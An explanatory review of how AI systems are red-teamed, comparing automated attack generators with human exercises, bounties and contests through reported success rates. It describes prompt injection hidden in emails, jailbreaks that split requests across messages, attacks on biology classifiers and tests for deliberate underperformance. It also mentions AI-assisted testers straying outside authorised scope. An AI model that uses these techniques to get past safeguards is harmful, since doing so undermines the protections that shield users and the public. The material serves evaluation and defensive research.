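Collapse remained a problem in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a red-teaming model trained by self-play, in which attackers and defenders improve against each other. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, note that the model settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. OpenAI found the finished model's attacks strongly diverse, but judged this by reading them rather than with a measure others could compare.

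A safeguard trained on automatically generated attacks may not stop other kinds of attack if the generated ones are too similar. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The researchers added generated attacks to a model's safety training, but the attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks that was not in the training then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

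### Remembering what worked

AutoRedTeamer keeps a memory to handle the huge number of ways transformations can be stacked. One agent builds a library of attacks. It searches for recent papers, scores them for novelty, turns promising methods into code and tests them on a small set of requests. The library started with four attacks devised by people, and the agent added eight.

A second agent runs the tests. For each request, it looks up similar past requests and the attacks that worked on them. It also has running totals of how often each attack was used, how often it succeeded and what it cost. A language model then chooses the next attack, and is supposed to balance proven combinations against little-used ones.

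On Llama-3.1-70B, this method succeeded 82% of the time, using about 14 model calls per test plus 82 to build the library. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its success rate was 28%, twice that of the next best method. On GPT-4o it reached 69%, compared with 76% for another method that needed about 60,000 calls to prepare.

The agent's eight attacks were about as useful as the four human ones. The human attacks alone succeeded 75% of the time, the agent's 78%, and all twelve together 82%. Adding the agent's attacks to the human ones raised the success rate by only seven percentage points, so the attacks must largely work on the same requests.

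AutoRedTeamer can also write its own requests from the names of 314 risk categories. Against a small Llama 3 model, these requests succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a fixed set that people curated for the same categories.

A memory of successes is biased towards whatever succeeded before. The library adds to this bias because a new attack is included only if it works on at least 30% of the validation requests. An attack that works 5% of the time would be excluded, even though it could be the most important one to know about if a safeguard stops everything else. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may overfit to one model's weaknesses, and that the language models inside it limit how varied its tests can be.

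### Making coverage part of the objective

A search with a higher success rate can find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment from *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for testing AI agents. A search that only refined known successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

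Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore made coverage a condition of the search. Their program tries to maximise the total severity of what it finds, subject to three constraints. It can keep at most 1,000 attacks, their diversity score must be at least 0.7, and their coverage must be at least 0.8, where

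coverage = categories with at least one finding ÷ 6

The six categories are kinds of model misbehaviour, such as leaking data or deliberately underperforming, rather than hazards like chemical weapons. A coverage of 0.8 means findings in at least five of the six.

On GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights anyone can download, the program found 47 vulnerabilities that experts then validated, spanning all six categories. Each finding cost about $12.50. With the same number of queries, three human experts found 12, fixed templates found 18 and an earlier automated method found 23. Comparing at equal queries favours the program, because people run out of time well before they reach the query limit.

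Removing the coverage constraint reduced the number of findings only from 47 to 44, but they now came from just two categories. Removing the diversity constraint left 39 findings in four categories, and the diversity score fell from 0.81 to 0.42. The coverage constraint was still on in this second test and should have required five categories, so it was not strict. Doubling the limit to 2,000 attacks produced only two more findings, and removing the limit produced only five more.

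The main weakness is that one finding is enough to cover a category, so the program can meet its goal by finding a single type of data leak and miss all the others. The study also has only one main target model, so the size of these effects may differ for other models.

AutoPI uses much finer categories, drawn from a taxonomy of prompt injection with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, it writes an attack for every sub-technique, then uses a grader's feedback to revise the attacks that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it found a working attack for more than 90% of the techniques, while no competing method exceeded 65%. Refining one strong known attack succeeded in fewer attempts, but with fewer techniques. AutoPI tests only one sub-technique at a time, while typical human-written attacks combine about three techniques.

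Tests can cover every risk category and every attack strategy but still leave many combinations of the two untested or without a successful attack. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a system that tests agents using nine risk categories and 12 attack strategies, which make 108 combinations. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy, but in one of its two test settings they covered only a little over 65 of the combinations.

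General searches can also miss weaknesses within their scope. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. A perfect search would never do worse with more options, so the unrestricted attacker must have neglected a technique that worked.

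### Agents that design their own tests

The programs described so far search for attacks using a procedure that people designed. In 2026, several research groups automated the design of the procedure as well. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites the test generator's code and keeps the versions that perform better. A full run costs $116 and takes about 15 hours. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes a system that records explanations of why attacks worked, in a form that later tests can disprove.

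These agents can collapse too. The system in *AgenticRed* (2026) evolves entire red-teaming programs, but it tends to arrive at similar designs generation after generation. The paper suggests this happens because the underlying language models learned about red-teaming from the same published research. That is harder to correct than an attacker repeating its own past attempts, which a diversity reward can discourage. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that people may still find classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

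## How human exercises are structured

Human testers repeat themselves too. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, warn that testers with open-ended instructions drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, and that rewarding easily recognised harms makes this worse. Designers can make an automated attacker less repetitive by changing its reward or memory, but organisers of a human exercise have to rely on whom they recruit, what access they give, what goals they set and which results they pay for.

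These choices also determine how strong the evidence from an exercise is. If nobody gets a toxin request past a biology classifier, that is stronger evidence that the classifier works when ten specialists tried for two weeks than when crowdworkers tried for half an hour each.

### Testers and access

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI organises testing by outsiders. OpenAI starts with a threat model, which sets out who might cause what harm to whom. Its staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and the outsiders then narrow or extend the list. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences and cybersecurity, so OpenAI needed different testers than for DALL-E 3, an image generator, where it worried more about misinformation and bias.

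Testing a biology safeguard requires getting past it and judging whether the model's answer would work, and few people can do both. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer in the company's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. A lawyer who gets past a biology classifier still needs a biologist to assess the output. Ahmad and colleagues expect this kind of testing to get harder as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to judge the risk.

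Outsiders also make the results more credible, since they have less reason to want the model to pass. They may still have their own interests. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access to a model can give testers a head start in research or business. Some developers keep standing networks of outsiders. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes one at Microsoft, an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts.

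The organisers then choose which version of the system to test. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | It is harder to use and may understate the final model's abilities |
| Model trained to refuse, without the full set of safeguards | Whether its refusals hold | It doesn't match the safety of the finished product |
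| Full model and system safeguards, before release | Whether the system's safeguards hold | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement used after release |
| Released product | Whether everything works together | Users already have it |

Even when a pre-release version has the full safeguards, a tester might send a hundred suspicious requests from one account and never find out whether account monitoring would have caught them.

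The interface also affects how people test. With API access, testers can run scripts, while in the ordinary chat product they see what a real user would face. OpenAI has used a platform that displays several answers side by side, which makes them quicker to compare but steers testers towards set tasks.

### Goals, time and rules

OpenAI gives red-teamers open-ended instructions when it wants to find new risks, and specifies the areas to test, threat models and reporting format when it wants structured results. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misinformation, sexual content and self-harm.

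*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated. Organisers gave people between 30 minutes, in the crowdworker exercise by Ganguli and colleagues, and two weeks. Some organisers also limited the attacks. Meta capped messages at 30 words in a 2021 exercise, and one contest gave no points to attacks that took too many turns. Such limits keep the work comparable but remove whole categories of attack, so a model that passes a test with a 30-word cap could still be vulnerable to every attack that needs a long message.

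Pay also varied. Participants in a Korean study of stereotypes received $38 for a short session, while security professionals received $2,000 for ten hours of attacking computer systems. The professionals were allowed to do almost anything except cause damage, and had to record which destructive actions would have been possible. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for AI attackers, by contrast, commonly tell the attacker to ignore ethical and legal limits, because its safety training may otherwise stop it.

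Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent for human testers, because the work involves thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material.

### Bounties and contests

A bounty pays for a result instead of for time. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The first team to answer all ten using several prompts would get $10,000, so OpenAI valued one reusable attack at two and a half times a set of separate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. OpenAI (2026) later raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. (Anthropic has also run a bounty, on its Constitutional Classifiers.)

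Requiring a jailbreak to succeed on every question is a stricter test than it may appear. Suppose a jailbreak gets one try at each question and has an independent 90% chance of success each time. It would pass a five-question test 59% of the time and a ten-question test 35% of the time, but it would almost certainly count as universal under FAR.AI's 75% threshold. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, at its discretion, which gives people a reason to report attacks that fall short.

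OpenAI vets its applicants and puts all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. This keeps dangerous attacks private, but outsiders cannot see how hard participants tried or how close they came to succeeding.

Public contests let in far more people. Gray Swan's first contest offered $40,000 in bounties for breaking as many models as possible as quickly as possible (Dziemian, 2024, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*). Rewarding speed favours tricks contestants already know. For a 2025 contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, Gray Swan offered four $250 awards for quality and creativity, including one for the most elegant exploit (*DEF CON 33 Prizes*). The company dropped speed as a criterion because access to the challenges was uneven, but the new prizes also gave people a reason to try something unusual.

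Gray Swan relaunched its arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents through prompt injection, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week. The rules required a human to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan would ban anyone who ignored an agent that misbehaved. Every model in the public arena has its guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, which sometimes use models without guardrails and admit only vetted testers who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

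Kahn reports that contestants in the 2024 arena could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Attacks on agents take more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive says that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. The arena still has a community of about 15,000, but only because the company has worked to keep it engaged. If participants in a future contest find fewer successful attacks, the cause may be a shortage of skilled attackers as well as, or instead of, stronger safeguards.

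Each format leaves its own doubts when testers find little.

| Format | Who takes part | What earns the money | Another explanation for finding little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Specialists invited by the developer | Their time | The weakness was outside the areas they had to test |
| Crowdwork | People with no special training | Short tasks | They lacked the time or skill |
| Bounty | Vetted applicants | Meeting a fixed standard | Attacks worked, but not on every question |
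| Public contest | Almost anyone | Doing better than other contestants | The ablest attackers stayed away or chose easier targets |

### Records and disputes

OpenAI asks its testers to record each prompt and answer, the kind of harm involved, how serious it is and why they gave it that rating. OpenAI's staff, rather than the testers, then decide whether the answer broke an existing policy. If no policy applies, the staff must decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

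Good records also let developers reuse the material from an exercise. After the DALL-E 3 exercise, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and used a classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. Ahmad and colleagues consider this reuse especially important because human testing takes so much time and money. They also warn that the findings go out of date as the system changes.

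In its 2025 DEF CON contest, Gray Swan scored submissions automatically and let contestants appeal if they thought the system had wrongly rejected a break. Human judges reviewed the appeals after the contest closed. Appeals can correct wrongful rejections, but contestants have no reason to report points they won for harmless answers, so the final count could still be too high.

### STAR, step by step

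STAR is a method from Google DeepMind that spreads people across the risks under test and gives them a procedure for disagreeing. Weidinger and colleagues tried it on one of the company's own models in January 2024, with 225 people attacking and 286 judging (many did both). It works as follows:

1. A program fills in a template with up to five parameters: the rule to break, how adversarial to be, the kind of use to imitate, a topic, and, for some rules, a demographic group. One tester might have to elicit a stereotype about Hispanic women while using the chatbot for entertainment and applying moderate pressure. The program chooses most of the values at random, but testers choose their own topic and commit to it before they start.
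2. The tester talks to the model, for about 16 turns on average, and marks which rules they think it broke.
3. Two other people rate the conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explain their ratings. If the attack targeted a demographic group, the raters normally belong to that group. Medical professionals rate medical conversations, and fact-checkers rate those about public affairs.
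4. If the ratings are at least two points apart, a third person reads the conversation and both explanations and gives another rating with reasons. The researchers keep all three ratings.

This produced 8,360 conversations. Attacking took 1,614 hours and judging took 1,622, so a budget that covers only the attacks leaves out about half the hours needed.

Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of up to 4,000 conversations from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and a 2023 contest at DEF CON, along with real conversations that users had flagged. A program grouped them into 20 clusters, which reviewers then labelled by topic. STAR's conversations were mostly on the topics its instructions had directed testers to, with 56% in its three largest clusters (gender and race bias, racism, and medical topics). Anthropic's three largest clusters held 52% of its conversations and DEF CON's held 43%, but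 those testers had concentrated on topics that the organisers had not chosen as main targets, such as help with malicious acts and private data.

By this rough measure, STAR did not spread testers more widely than open-ended instructions did. It did give the organisers control over which areas the testers covered, which is the benefit Weidinger and colleagues emphasise in their conclusion. The comparison was not a controlled trial, since the exercises used different models and testers, and the clusters may partly reflect the models' writing styles.

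None of the exercises matched real use well. About 30% of user-flagged conversations were in a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 2% of the conversations from each exercise.

The random parameters also let the researchers look for failures that appear only when parameters are combined. Race and gender together predicted the model's failures significantly better than the two considered separately. But measuring combinations takes a lot of work because each one needs its own conversations. Testing ten hazards against 12 attack categories, with 30 conversations for each pair, would take 3,600 conversations, or about 1,400 hours of attacking and judging at STAR's pace. A strong biology classifier would probably take much longer to attack than a chatbot's rules on stereotypes.

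Raters matched to the group were slightly more likely than other raters to say the model had broken the rule (45% of cases against 39%). (The paper's text gives 30% for the other raters, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The difference was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but not for stereotypes. Matching the attackers to the group had no significant effect on how often they succeeded.

Agreement between raters was only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some raters thought that if a user had tricked the model into a harmful answer, the user was to blame and the model had not broken the rule. On that view no jailbreak would count as a success, so organisers have to decide before testing starts whether such answers break the rule. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both sides carefully, but they didn't measure whether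 arbitration made the verdicts more accurate.

STAR may suit experts less well. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that specialists could treat the parameters as starting points, because strict instructions might keep them from using what they know.

### How instructions change the results

STAR varied its instructions to direct people, but did not test whether different wording would have changed the results. Feffer and colleagues studied this with AI attackers. From their review, they identified 13 ways instructions differ. Four concern the text: how specific the domain is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples or definitions of harm. The rest concern the testers' expertise, the target, the rules, the testers' role, how results are evaluated, required format, limits on time and resources, whether people work at the same time, and incentives.

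The researchers took the instructions from five real human exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broad version named physical harm in general, the middle version named loss of life, and the specific version added instructions for making a particular toxin.

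An attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Goal: broad / middling / specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
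| Examples: included / absent | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: included / absent | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Overall success rates were higher for broad and specific goals than for moderately specific ones. The increase from moderately specific to specific goals came entirely from psychological harm, where the rates were 20.7% for broad goals, 16.0% for moderately specific ones and 22.7% for specific ones. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell steadily as the goal became more specific. Each specific goal was a single example, so a different toxin or form of self-harm might have changed the pattern.

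A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a better test. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the toxin instructions 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals that vaguer requests avoid. An attacker with a broad goal can also settle for a milder harm. A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard stops help with toxins needs the rate for the toxin instructions, even though it is lower.

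The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence because the researchers did not add or remove these features. Two of the five original exercises included examples and two included definitions, so each comparison sets two exercises against three that also differed in other ways. When a stronger model wrote the attacks, both effects were in the same direction. But neither passed the study's main significance test until the researchers dropped the term that accounted for other differences between the exercises.

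Feffer and colleagues argue that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. In their analysis, a typical change of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. But all five models were fairly easy to attack. When the researchers added a much better defended proprietary model, the factor for a change of model rose to about 5.7.

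No people took part in the experiment, so applying its results to human testers requires inference. One language model rewrote instructions from human exercises, and another followed them. People might respond differently, partly because they have no safety training. Feffer and colleagues suggest, for example, that definitions may lower success by triggering safety refusals, which would not happen with a human attacker. The researchers present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a substitute for them.

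Their broadest claim is that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, so an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attackers succeeded and not whether they found harms outside their instructions. STAR is closer to direct evidence, since its testers mostly found what the organisers had sent them to look for.

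Human testers can work within loose limits. Those at Anthropic and DEF CON explored areas that nobody had singled out, and OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's own voice. Payment can make the limits much tighter. Someone competing for OpenAI's biology bounty earns the full reward only by clearing the set questions, and so has little reason to explore weaknesses outside them.

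Feffer and colleagues therefore want organisers to publish their instructions alongside their success rates, or to describe them using the 13 dimensions if the full text would help attackers. Some of the reports they reviewed mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. When such a report lists no chemical weapons failures, readers can't tell whether the safeguards held or the testers were never told to test them.

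## What people and programs each contribute

People mostly find the problems their instructions point them to, while generated tests are limited mainly by their lists, grader and attacker model. The usual advice is to use both. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends automated attacks for broad coverage and human attackers for depth. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) calls the two complementary because people add creativity to the scale that programs provide. This is plausible, but it needs to be stated more precisely before it can be tested.

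Two methods complement each other if splitting a budget between them finds weaknesses that spending it all on either one would miss. A weakness is a distinct way past the safeguards, so 500 rewordings of one role-play count as one weakness. In a hypothetical example, a developer has $100,000 to spend and five weaknesses to find, A to E.

| How the developer spends the money | Successful attacks | Weaknesses found |
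|---|---|---|
| All on generated tests | 9,000 | A, B, C, D |
| All on human testers | 60 | A, B, E |
| Half on each | 4,500 | A, B, C, E |

The methods complement each other, because a split budget finds both E, which the generated tests miss, and C, which the human testers miss. But it misses D, so whether to split the budget depends on how serious D and E are. The number of successful attacks doesn't help with this decision, because it halves when the developer splits the budget even though the number of weaknesses found stays at four.

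Comparisons of testing methods have to keep the budget fixed because almost any extra testing finds something. If a developer adds a month of human testing to a finished automated run and finds a new problem, another month of automated testing might have found it too.

### One expert and a random search

In a July 2026 FAR.AI study, Timm and colleagues directly compared human and random choices of attack components. They built a toolkit of 67 components. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and the rest add to it, disguise it or follow up on the answer. A program combined components at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand. All the attacks were static, and both sets were spread about evenly across the core strategies.

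The team tested four flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so they used a three-stage funnel.

| Stage | Requests in each of five domains | Successes needed to continue or pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

An attack that passed a stage for one model and domain advanced only for that combination. The first stage took 240,000 attempts and probably discarded few good attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests would pass it about 97% of the time, ignoring grading errors.

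The next table counts the attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert (of 500) | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many attacks. At the rates in the table, random search would need about 6,100 attacks on Grok 4.5 and 12,800 on Gemini 3.1 Pro to match the expert's totals. Many of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains, while most of those from random search worked in only one.

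None of this shows that the expert found different weaknesses. The expert relied on a small set of effective components, so the 385 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 must include many variations on the same ideas.

To check whether the expert had found new weak points, Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by the success rate of random attacks, then by the success rate of the expert's attacks. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means an identical order, so a typical combination moved by only about one place. If the expert had been finding new kinds of weakness, some domains that resisted random attacks should have been vulnerable to the expert's, which would have changed the order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed.

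The correlation alone can't establish this. If a model's chemistry safeguards are poor all round, chemistry might come near the top of both rankings even if the random attacks and the expert's got past the safeguards by different mechanisms. But results for individual components also support it. Timm and colleagues picked out five components that the expert used far more often than the random search did. In the random run, all five raised the success rate of the attacks that contained them, while five that the expert left out had almost no effect or lowered it. The expert was therefore choosing effective components from among those the program was also using.

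A program could have learned much of this from the random results. The study didn't include a second automated round that favoured the successful components, so it doesn't show how much of the expert's advantage a program could match.

All ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3 came from the expert's set, which hints that the expert contributed more than a higher success rate. But if the expert's success rate there was twelve times the random one, as on Grok 4.5, ten successes in 500 expert attacks would correspond to one or two in 1,000 random attacks. A random search of that size would find none about a fifth of the time by chance.

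The study can't settle what free-form human testing adds, because the expert worked under limits that most human testers don't face. The expert couldn't invent techniques or change approach after reading an answer, and the even spread across core strategies prevented concentrating on the best one. If no combination of the 67 components could reach a weakness, neither the expert nor the program could find it. With only one expert, the study also can't separate the general value of human testing from this person's contribution. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and expects that a skilled attacker who could learn from what worked would find many more ways in.

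### Testers with more freedom

Crucible is a public platform that challenges users to get past a language model's defences, for example by making it reveal a secret. Users can attack however they like. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of their cases, while users who worked only by hand solved 47.6%.

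Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8.0, partly because the researchers' initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests automated and those with ten or fewer manual. Users also chose their own methods, so those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that comparing human and automated attacks can mislead because human attackers vary widely in skill and a human attempt requires far more resources than an automated one.

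In the automated group, the 160 cases that used only automation had a success rate of 76.9%, and the 187 that also included manual sessions had a rate of 63.1%. People who get stuck working by hand may turn to a script, which would put many of the hardest cases in the mixed group, so the lower rate doesn't mean that human involvement hurt.

Manual and automated attacks complement each other if each solves challenges that the other doesn't. In Mulla and colleagues' results, the two methods mostly solved the same challenges, with 27 of the 30 solved by both, though the data don't show whether they exploited the same weaknesses. One challenge was solved only by hand, but only about two users had tried to automate it. Two were solved only with automation. On one of those, about 17 users tried by hand and all failed, while nine of about 16 who used automation succeeded. The other is doubtful,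 because only about four users tried it by hand and the paper's text gives a manual solving time for it, which suggests that someone did solve it by hand.

An older programme at Scale AI, run when GPT-4 was the leading model, had people build on automated results. *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Slack, Wang and colleagues, describes how the programme tested whether GPT-4 would help with malware. An automated scanner first sent 240 prompts ten times each. Then 14 generalists, chosen for their skill at attacking models rather than knowledge of malware, held conversations of up to five turns. Finally, 27 specialists in security and computing did the same in two groups. One group got the same instructions as the generalists, and the other also got examples of successful attacks by the scanner and the generalists to build on.

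The generalists reported success in about 80% of their conversations, more than either group of specialists. The scanner had the lowest success rate, even though it counted any answer containing code as a success. The specialists' successes were more severe on average, but all the human testers rated their own results. On tasks without examples, the specialists who had seen examples elsewhere succeeded 52% of the time, and the other specialists 46%. A gap that small could be due to differences between the individual specialists in each group.

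The range of topics is the best evidence in this programme that people and programs complement each other. When Slack and colleagues mapped the conversations by meaning, those based on examples covered the widest range, including some topics that the scanner had tried and other people had rarely explored. The scanner's attacks seldom worked, but some of them led people to neglected topics. The budgets were unequal here too, since the group with examples benefited from two earlier rounds of work. A fairer comparison would give the other specialists extra time equivalent to those rounds.

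### A closer match from penetration testing

For *Beyond Automation*, a penetration testing study, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs by experience and gave each person eight hours to attack the same computer network. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent, and the other couldn't use any language model.

The group with AI made 104 distinct findings and the group without it made 62. The groups had 46 findings in common, so 58 came only from the AI-assisted group and 16 only from the unaided group. Eleven of those 16 were rated high or critical.

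Yu and colleagues also ran the AI agent on its own for eight hours. It made 22 findings, compared with an average of 15.3 for people with AI and 5.6 for people without it. The 40 people account for 120 of the 128 findings on the study's full list, so the other eight must have come from the agent alone.

All three approaches therefore found things that the others missed, but that doesn't quite meet the definition of complementarity. Combining the two groups' findings uses 40 people's time, and 40 people with AI might also have found the extra 16. The fair comparison is between 20 people with AI and a team of ten with AI and ten without. Yu and colleagues could estimate this from their own data by repeatedly drawing ten testers from each group and counting their combined findings.

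A mixed team might do better because people who all use the same model may share its habits, which reduces what each additional tester adds. Of the 13 AI-assisted testers who got from the network's public-facing part into its internal part, 12 used the same entry point. Two unaided testers got in through a gateway that none of the AI-assisted testers managed to exploit.

Testers working with AI also got further into the network. Thirteen of the 20 AI-assisted testers reached the internal part, compared with three of the 20 unaided ones. The agent alone didn't reach it, but one failed run is weak evidence, since seven of the AI-assisted testers failed too. However, fifteen of the AI-assisted testers attacked something outside the authorised scope, compared with two of the unaided ones.

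### If people only set goals and judge results

As AI attackers improve, people might mainly choose what to test and assess the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system that divides the work this way. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, runs them, grades the answers and writes a report. The three researchers, who work for the company that built both this system and Crucible, say the system cuts weeks of work to hours. In their test on Meta's Llama Scout, about 85% of attacks succeeded, and no one had to write code.

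People will probably do less of the work of running attacks. The program built by Wei and colleagues found almost four times as many vulnerabilities as three human experts with the same number of queries, and the lone agent in the penetration test had more findings than the average tester. But the Llama Scout result shows that known methods work on a model released in 2025. An agent with a library of such methods can combine them quickly, but that doesn't show how well it would find a new one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still describes manual red-teaming as critical for discovering new kinds of attack.

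The penetration testers also guided the AI while it worked. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions by the 20 AI-assisted testers, and in nearly half of them the tester told the AI what to do next. When the AI reported that it had run out of ways to attack, one tester asked it to look more broadly, and it went on to break into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped. A third moved the AI away from an application where it had stalled and got inside through another one. The lone agent kept working on the first application and collected its 22 findings without getting any further.

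A stronger model might make these decisions well by itself. The testers used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused this kind of work, so the study doesn't show how much steering the best current models need.

Even if people only set goals and judged results, both jobs would greatly affect the outcome. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions still affected the results when a stronger model wrote the attacks, so a stronger model doesn't make up for a badly chosen goal. Judging also takes scarce skills. In Scale AI's programme, the generalists flagged 59% of their successful attacks as needing an expert to assess the harm. Automation also produces more output to review, and Feffer and colleagues report that checking their generated attacks meant reading accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

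Practice has changed more slowly than the tools. In *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 red-teamers interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, though those interviews predate the agents of 2026. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes deciding for each task whether to automate it, have people do it with AI help, or reserve it for people. This seems more useful than one rule for the whole process, because the evidence for automation is much stronger for running variations than for deciding where to look or when to stop.

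### A combined evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer has built a classifier to block requests for help making biological toxins, and evaluates it using people and programs in turn.

1. The team writes a threat model. The attacker has some university biology, an ordinary paid account and a month to spare. Biologists write 40 harmful requests and define what counts as usable help. The team also sets a limit on false refusals and hires two groups of testers, one of which will have no contact with the project until the end.
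2. Six people from the first group attack the system for a week. They find three ways through. Two are kinds of role-play that the developer's generated tests already include. The third is new to the team and involves spreading a request over several messages that each look harmless.
3. The testers and an engineer work out why the new attack succeeds: the classifier scores each message separately. They list what could vary without changing that mechanism and choose five ways to divide a request and four languages. With 40 requests, this makes a family of 800 tests. They set aside 360 tests, covering three of the divisions and three of the languages, for training. The other 440 all use a division or language that the training tests don't, and the team holds them out.
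4. A language model writes all 800 tests and a program runs them. The automated grader marks 240 answers as successful attacks, a rate of 30%.
5. Reviewers with biology training read 100 of the 240 flagged answers and find that 85 give real help. They also read 140 of the 560 unflagged answers and find seven that the grader missed. This suggests about 204 real successes among the flagged answers and 28 among the rest, so the corrected rate is 29%.
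6. The developer changes the classifier to read whole conversations and retrains it on the 360 training tests, together with long harmless conversations. On a separate set of harmless conversations, false refusals rise from 1.0% to 1.4%, which is within the limit.
7. The team reruns the tests and some others.
8. The second group of testers attacks the repaired system. They have the same threat model and the same amount of time as the first group, but know nothing about the earlier attacks or the repair.

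The retest in step 7 might produce these results, after correcting for grading errors.

| Attacks | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 360 tests used in training | 29% | 0% |
| 440 held-out tests from the same family | 29% | 6% |
| A new automated search for ways to divide requests | 34% | 17% |
| The two kinds of role-play | 12% | 12% |

The 0% shows only that the training worked. The 6% measures how well the repair carries over to new divisions and languages, and the 17% measures what happens when an attacker can adapt to the repaired system. The role-play row shows that fixing one mechanism may do nothing for another. None of the rows covers attacks that nobody on the project has thought of, which is why the second group's ignorance is useful. If its testers find a new way through, that can start another round at step 3.

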